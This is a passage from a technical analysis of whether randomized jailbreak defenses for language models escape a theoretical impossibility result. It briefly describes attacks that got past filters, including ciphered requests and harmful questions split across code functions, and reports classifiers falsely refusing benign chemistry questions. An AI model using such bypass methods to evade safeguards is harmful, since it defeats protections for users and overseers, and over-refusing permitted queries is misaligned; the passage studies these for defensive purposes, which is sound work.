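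Theorem 8.2, a discrete version of the intermediate value theorem, is more informative about text. If we turn a safe prompt into an unsafe one through a series of edits, some single edit takes the score from below τ to τ or higher. Suppose τ = 0.5 and the scores along the way are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The second edit crosses the threshold, and none of these prompts scores exactly 0.5. A wrapper can leave the prompt that scores 0.4 unchanged and replace the one that scores 0.7, so it can still be complete.

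The defense may have to treat two very similar texts very differently, though. If the designer requires that one edit change the expected score after the defense by at most 0.05, and that safe texts keep their scores, then the text that scored 0.7 must still average at least 0.35. This limits the margin of safety on actual text without assuming continuity, but it doesn't force any text to the threshold.

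### Unstable refusals

Bhatt and colleagues list "temperature boundary instability" among the predictions of their stochastic theorem and cite one empirical study as confirmation. Their reference list credits the study to "Y. Yuan et al.", but its only author is Erik Larsen.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each reply to be a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label.

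Part of this instability comes from borderline labels. The average across models was 24.9%, but it falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal. Instability also rose with temperature. Across the five runs at each temperature, the average share of requests with mixed labels was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

The mixed labels at temperature 0 are surprising, since greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. But Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies for only 17.6% of requests. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences on the graphics processors caused the variation. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical replies.

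Larsen sent the requests straight to the models, with no wrapper or system prompt, so the study has no expected score after a defense to compare with the theorem. He also didn't measure how the compliance rate changes between similar requests, which a test of continuity would need.

His results support treating the score of a text as an average over possible replies, because a single reply can be misleading. But mixed labels don't show that a prompt is near the threshold. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, there is a 64% chance that 20 runs will include both outcomes, even though the compliance rate is far below a threshold of 0.5.

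Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. Requests about self-harm were the most stable. This suggests that models' replies vary most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful, although Larsen assigned the categories by keyword and calls this part of his analysis exploratory.

### Impossibility arguments that need no continuity

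Several arguments from 2025 and 2026 put limits on defenses without any notion of closeness between prompts. This avoids the problems with text, but each argument has its own assumptions. The argument about unverifiable facts in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, described earlier, assumes that an attack and a legitimate request look identical to the agent. Its chance of carrying out the attack and its chance of blocking the legitimate request then add up to 1, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that such a pair need not exist in every deployment. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, treating prompts as a countable set of strings and guardrails as programs that check proofs. The statement his checker fails to prove is about the length of the programs that can output a given prompt, and it is unclear why a filter would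 have to prove it to block an attack. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) assume that a filter runs much faster than the model it protects, and that some puzzles can't be solved without a set amount of computing time. They then construct a model that can find harmful instructions hidden in such puzzles, while the prompts look innocent to any filter that fast. They show that such models exist, but not that every model is like this. Similar gaps do exist in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* describes an attack in which researchers wrote forbidden requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could not decode the requests and let them through, and the models decoded and answered them.

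## Which randomized defenses meet the conditions on the expected score

Suppose the prompt space is connected and the score f is continuous. Whether Theorem 9.2 applies to a randomized defense then depends on two checks: is the expected score g continuous, and does g equal f on every safe prompt? The answers for four common types of defense are:

| Defense | Is g continuous? | Does g equal f on safe prompts? |
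|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | No | Only if it blocks no safe prompt |
| Random refusal with a continuous pass probability | Yes | Only if every safe prompt always passes |
| Noise or random edits to every prompt | Usually | Rarely |
| Random paraphrase | Usually | Rarely |

The theorem applies only when the answer to both questions is yes, so it does not apply to most designs. The examples and bounds used below to reach these answers are not in the paper unless credited to it.

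### When the expected score is continuous

Bhatt and colleagues call the continuity of g "a nontrivial assumption". It requires the distribution of outputs to vary continuously with the prompt "in a suitable sense". According to the Defense Trilemma website, g is continuous if the output distribution varies weakly continuously and f is bounded and continuous. Weak continuity means that as one prompt approaches another, the average of any bounded continuous function over the first prompt's outputs approaches its average over the second's. The expected score g is the average of f, which is such a function, so g is continuous.

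Without a bound on f, g can jump even where the output distribution is weakly continuous. Suppose a defense leaves the prompt 0.5 alone, but at a distance d from 0.5 it has probability d of substituting a prompt that scores 1/d. Close to 0.5 it almost never makes a substitution, so the output distribution is weakly continuous at 0.5. But the rare substitutions add d × 1/d = 1 to the average score however small d is, so g jumps at 0.5. This can't happen if scores stay between 0 and 1.

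Many defenses are filters that pass x unchanged with probability p(x) and otherwise substitute a fixed safe prompt. If the substitute scores s, then

g(x) = p(x) f(x) + (1 − p(x)) s.

If p is continuous, so is g. The filter changes the average score of x by (1 − p(x)) × (f(x) − s), which is zero only if x always passes or already scores s. Near the boundary, f(x) is above s, so the filter must pass safe prompts there every time to preserve their scores.

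### Hard cut-offs

The earlier wrapper that maps every prompt at or above 0.5 to 0 is Bhatt and colleagues' Counterexample C.2. Its g rises towards 0.5 and then drops to 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Classifiers with a threshold make the same kind of jump. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop answers about chemical weapons and similar topics. As the model writes, one classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold.

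A filter that escapes the theorem can still be unsafe. If the cut-off in C.2 were set at 0.6 by mistake, g would still jump, but every prompt from 0.5 up to 0.6 would get through. Real classifiers make more complicated mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier filters by splitting a harmful question across several functions in a piece of code and asking the model to reassemble it. The newer system checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That is a good result, though it comes from the system's developer,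 and the remaining failure has nothing to do with continuity.

### Random refusal

A filter meets both conditions if its pass probability is continuous and equals 1 on every safe prompt. By continuity, the pass probability is also 1 at any boundary prompt that has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, and nearly 1 at unsafe prompts close to that boundary prompt.

Let f(x) = x and τ = 0.5 again, and suppose the refusal probability rises by at most 5 per unit of distance. The prompt 0.52 is 0.02 from the boundary, so the filter refuses it at most 10% of the time. If the filter refuses it exactly 10% of the time and the substitute scores 0, the average score is 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468, which is below the threshold.

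A prompt that scores 0.52 may be barely worse than a safe one, but the problem is more serious when the score rises steeply. At a slope of 23.63, the steepest in the paper's GPT-3.5 Turbo data, the score would rise from 0.5 to 1 over a distance of about 0.021, and this filter would pass the worst possible prompt at least 89% of the time.

The problem arises only where unsafe prompts come close to safe ones. In the earlier example with a flat boundary from x = 0.5 to x = 0.7, the refusal probability can rise to 1 before the first unsafe prompt.

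### Noise and random edits

Randomized smoothing, a technique from image recognition, adds random noise to an input many times and combines the results. This makes g continuous even if f is not. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) restates the standard lemma for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If a function takes values between 0 and 1, its average under noise of standard deviation σ has a slope of at most about 0.4/σ, and the limit is lower where the average is close to 0 or 1. For functions that already have a Lipschitz constant, *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives a bound that is never worse than that constant or the general bound.

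However, noise generally fails the second check. For example, if f(x) = x² on the real line and τ = 0.25, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 adds 0.01 to every prompt's average score. The theorem doesn't apply to this defense because the noise makes safe prompts slightly worse. At the boundary, the average score is 0.26, which is above the threshold. If f is a straight line, such as f(x) = x, the errors cancel and noise leaves every average unchanged, but a score confined between 0 and 1 can't be a straight line everywhere unless it is constant.

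*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise also has no direct equivalent for text. The best-known substitute is random edits. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses them to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the user receives an answer that agrees with the majority. The method relies on the fact that one kind of attack, a nonsense string added to the end of a request, often stops working after a few random changes.

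Random edits smooth much less than Gaussian noise does. If two prompts differ in one character and the defense overwrites a random 10% of the characters, it erases the difference only 10% of the time. The average score of a single edited copy can therefore still differ by up to 0.9 between the two prompts.

The majority vote makes the system's chance of refusal rise more steeply with the chance per copy. Suppose the system refuses when at least five of ten copies produce a refusal. If each copy has a 40% chance of refusal, the system refuses 37% of the time, and at 60% per copy it refuses 83% of the time. With any fixed number of copies, the system's chance of refusal is a continuous function of the chance per copy, but it approaches a hard cut-off as the number of copies grows.

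SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, two small open models, the attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which gives about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They instead assume only that an attack fails with at least a chosen probability after k changes.

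### Random paraphrase

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemanticSmooth, which replaces the character edits with seven kinds of rewriting by a language model, including synonyms, translation and summary. The model's probabilities can shift gradually between prompts, so g may well be continuous.

Preserving the score is harder. A summary can remove the fictional story that makes a harmful request look acceptable, but it can also remove the context that makes another request harmless. A paraphrase preserves the expected score only if the resulting changes in score cancel exactly for every safe prompt.

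If g is continuous, a rewriter that lowers the average score of every unsafe prompt just above τ by at least, say, 0.1 can't meet this condition. It must also lower the average scores of safe prompts just below τ by nearly 0.1, wherever the two kinds of prompt meet.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, compare both methods with their own, DR-Smoothing, which first damages each copy and then rewrites it. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are automated attacks that write persuasive prompts in ordinary language. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, with learned selection of rewrites for the last two defenses, the results were:

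| Defense | Instructions followed | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 56% | 64% |
| SmoothLLM | 44.0% | 34% | 56% |
| SemanticSmooth | 58.7% | 24% | 38% |
| DR-Smoothing | 61.2% | 12% | 31% |

Every defense made the model worse at following harmless instructions, and none stopped all the attacks. All the models in the comparison predate 2025, so the attack rates are weak evidence about current models.

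The loss of accuracy also doesn't show whether the defense preserves the safety score. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a letter in lowercase, and after the edits the model ignores that requirement, which makes the answer less useful but no less safe. To run the second check, someone would have to measure the safety score of safe prompts before and after the defense.

### The price of escape

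A designer can keep g continuous and still get a complete defense by refusing some safe prompts near the boundary. In the example with f(x) = x, the refusal probability can be 0 up to x = 0.4, rise linearly to 1 at x = 0.5 and stay at 1, with the prompt 0 replacing any refused prompt. Drawing a cut-off uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.5 for each request, and refusing prompts above it, gives these probabilities.

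No unsafe prompt gets through, and no average exceeds 0.4. The defense affects only those safe prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. The prompt 0.45, for example, passes only half the time, so its average drops from 0.45 to 0.225. If few legitimate users send such prompts, this defense avoids the theorem's impossibility result with little loss of usefulness.

The refusal probability needs some distance in which to rise. Suppose the pass probability p has Lipschitz constant K. The designer wants every prompt in one group to pass with probability at least 1 − α, and every prompt in another group to pass with probability at most β. For any x in the first group and y in the second,

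1 − α − β ≤ p(x) − p(y) ≤ K × distance(x, y).

The two groups must therefore be at least (1 − α − β)/K apart. The prompts between them form a buffer zone, where the filter doesn't have to pass or block reliably. With α = β = 0.01 and K = 5, the buffer zone is at least 0.98/5 = 0.196 wide. A filter that blocks everything from 0.5 upwards can then reliably pass prompts only up to 0.304. If it reliably passes everything below 0.5, it can't reliably block anything below 0.696.

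Smoothing with Gaussian noise requires an even wider zone. Suppose the filter passes a prompt if a hard classifier accepts a noisy copy of it. The full lemma limits the slope more tightly when the pass probability is near 0 or 1, so going from 99% to 1% takes a distance of at least 4.65σ. With σ = 0.08, the maximum slope is about 5, but the zone is at least 0.37 wide.

The derivation of the buffer zone doesn't require a connected space or a continuous score, so it also applies to text. If one edit can change the pass probability by at most 0.05, prompts that must pass have to be at least 20 edits away from prompts that must be blocked. Many harmless and harmful requests differ by a single word, so a text filter probably has to be much less smooth than this. A designer who doesn't need the pass probability to change gradually can use a hard cut-off, which requires no buffer zone.

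The Defense Trilemma's *Defense Dilemma* page describes a different trade-off, in which K limits how fast a deterministic wrapper's output moves. The critical value of K is G/ℓ − 1, where G is the slope of the score at the boundary and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's moves. When K is below this value, some region of prompts provably stays unsafe. The page concludes that no K escapes both sides of the dilemma, but the theorem does not rule out success when K is above the critical value.

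### Small changes to safe prompts

Few real defenses leave every safe score unchanged. Suppose g differs from f by at most ε on safe prompts, as in the paper's Theorem 4.5 for deterministic wrappers. The same proof works for a randomized defense. The difference g − f is at least −ε on the safe region and, by continuity, at the boundary prompt z. Since f(z) = τ, g(z) is at least τ − ε.

This is informative only if ε, the largest change to any safe prompt, is small. Developers usually publish an average rather than this maximum. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of queries during a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. That figure may include correct refusals, so the false refusal rate could be lower.

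Suppose a random filter had the same rate, all of its refusals were false, τ was 0.5, and the substitute scored 0. If the filter refused every safe prompt with probability 0.0005, no safe score would change by more than 0.00025, and g would have to reach at least 0.49975. But if it always refused one kind of borderline prompt that made up one query in 2,000 and passed every other safe prompt, ε could be as high as 0.5, and the guarantee that g reaches at least 0 would be trivial.

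False refusals cluster in practice. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 chemistry questions from users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model hadn't refused, about nine times as much. That 3.4% is an average, and the rate for the questions closest to the boundary could be far higher. Both of these systems use hard cut-offs, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but a filter with a gradual response could have equally uneven refusals.

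### The paper's grid experiment

Bhatt and colleagues' experiments don't test Theorem 9.2. In the simulation described earlier, on the 82 filled cells of the GPT-3.5 Turbo grid, wrappers with a longer reach left fewer unsafe cells:

| Maximum steps | Unsafe cells left |
|---|---|
| No defense | 66 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 |

The result fits the analysis of hard cut-offs, since these wrappers are discontinuous. But the simulated wrappers have the advantage of being given every cell's score, which a real filter would have to estimate.

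The paper also tests its theorem about regions that stay unsafe, using a smooth wrapper that moves each cell almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. But a defender is unlikely to choose a wrapper that moves prompts in that direction. The wrapper also moved all 82 cells, although the theorem requires it to leave safe ones unchanged.

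Every wrapper in these experiments is deterministic, so the paper doesn't measure g for any randomized defense. Measuring it would be laborious but possible. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees that about 18,500 samples per prompt are enough to estimate the true average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Repeating this for safe prompts near the boundary would give only a lower limit on ε, since some untested prompt might change more.
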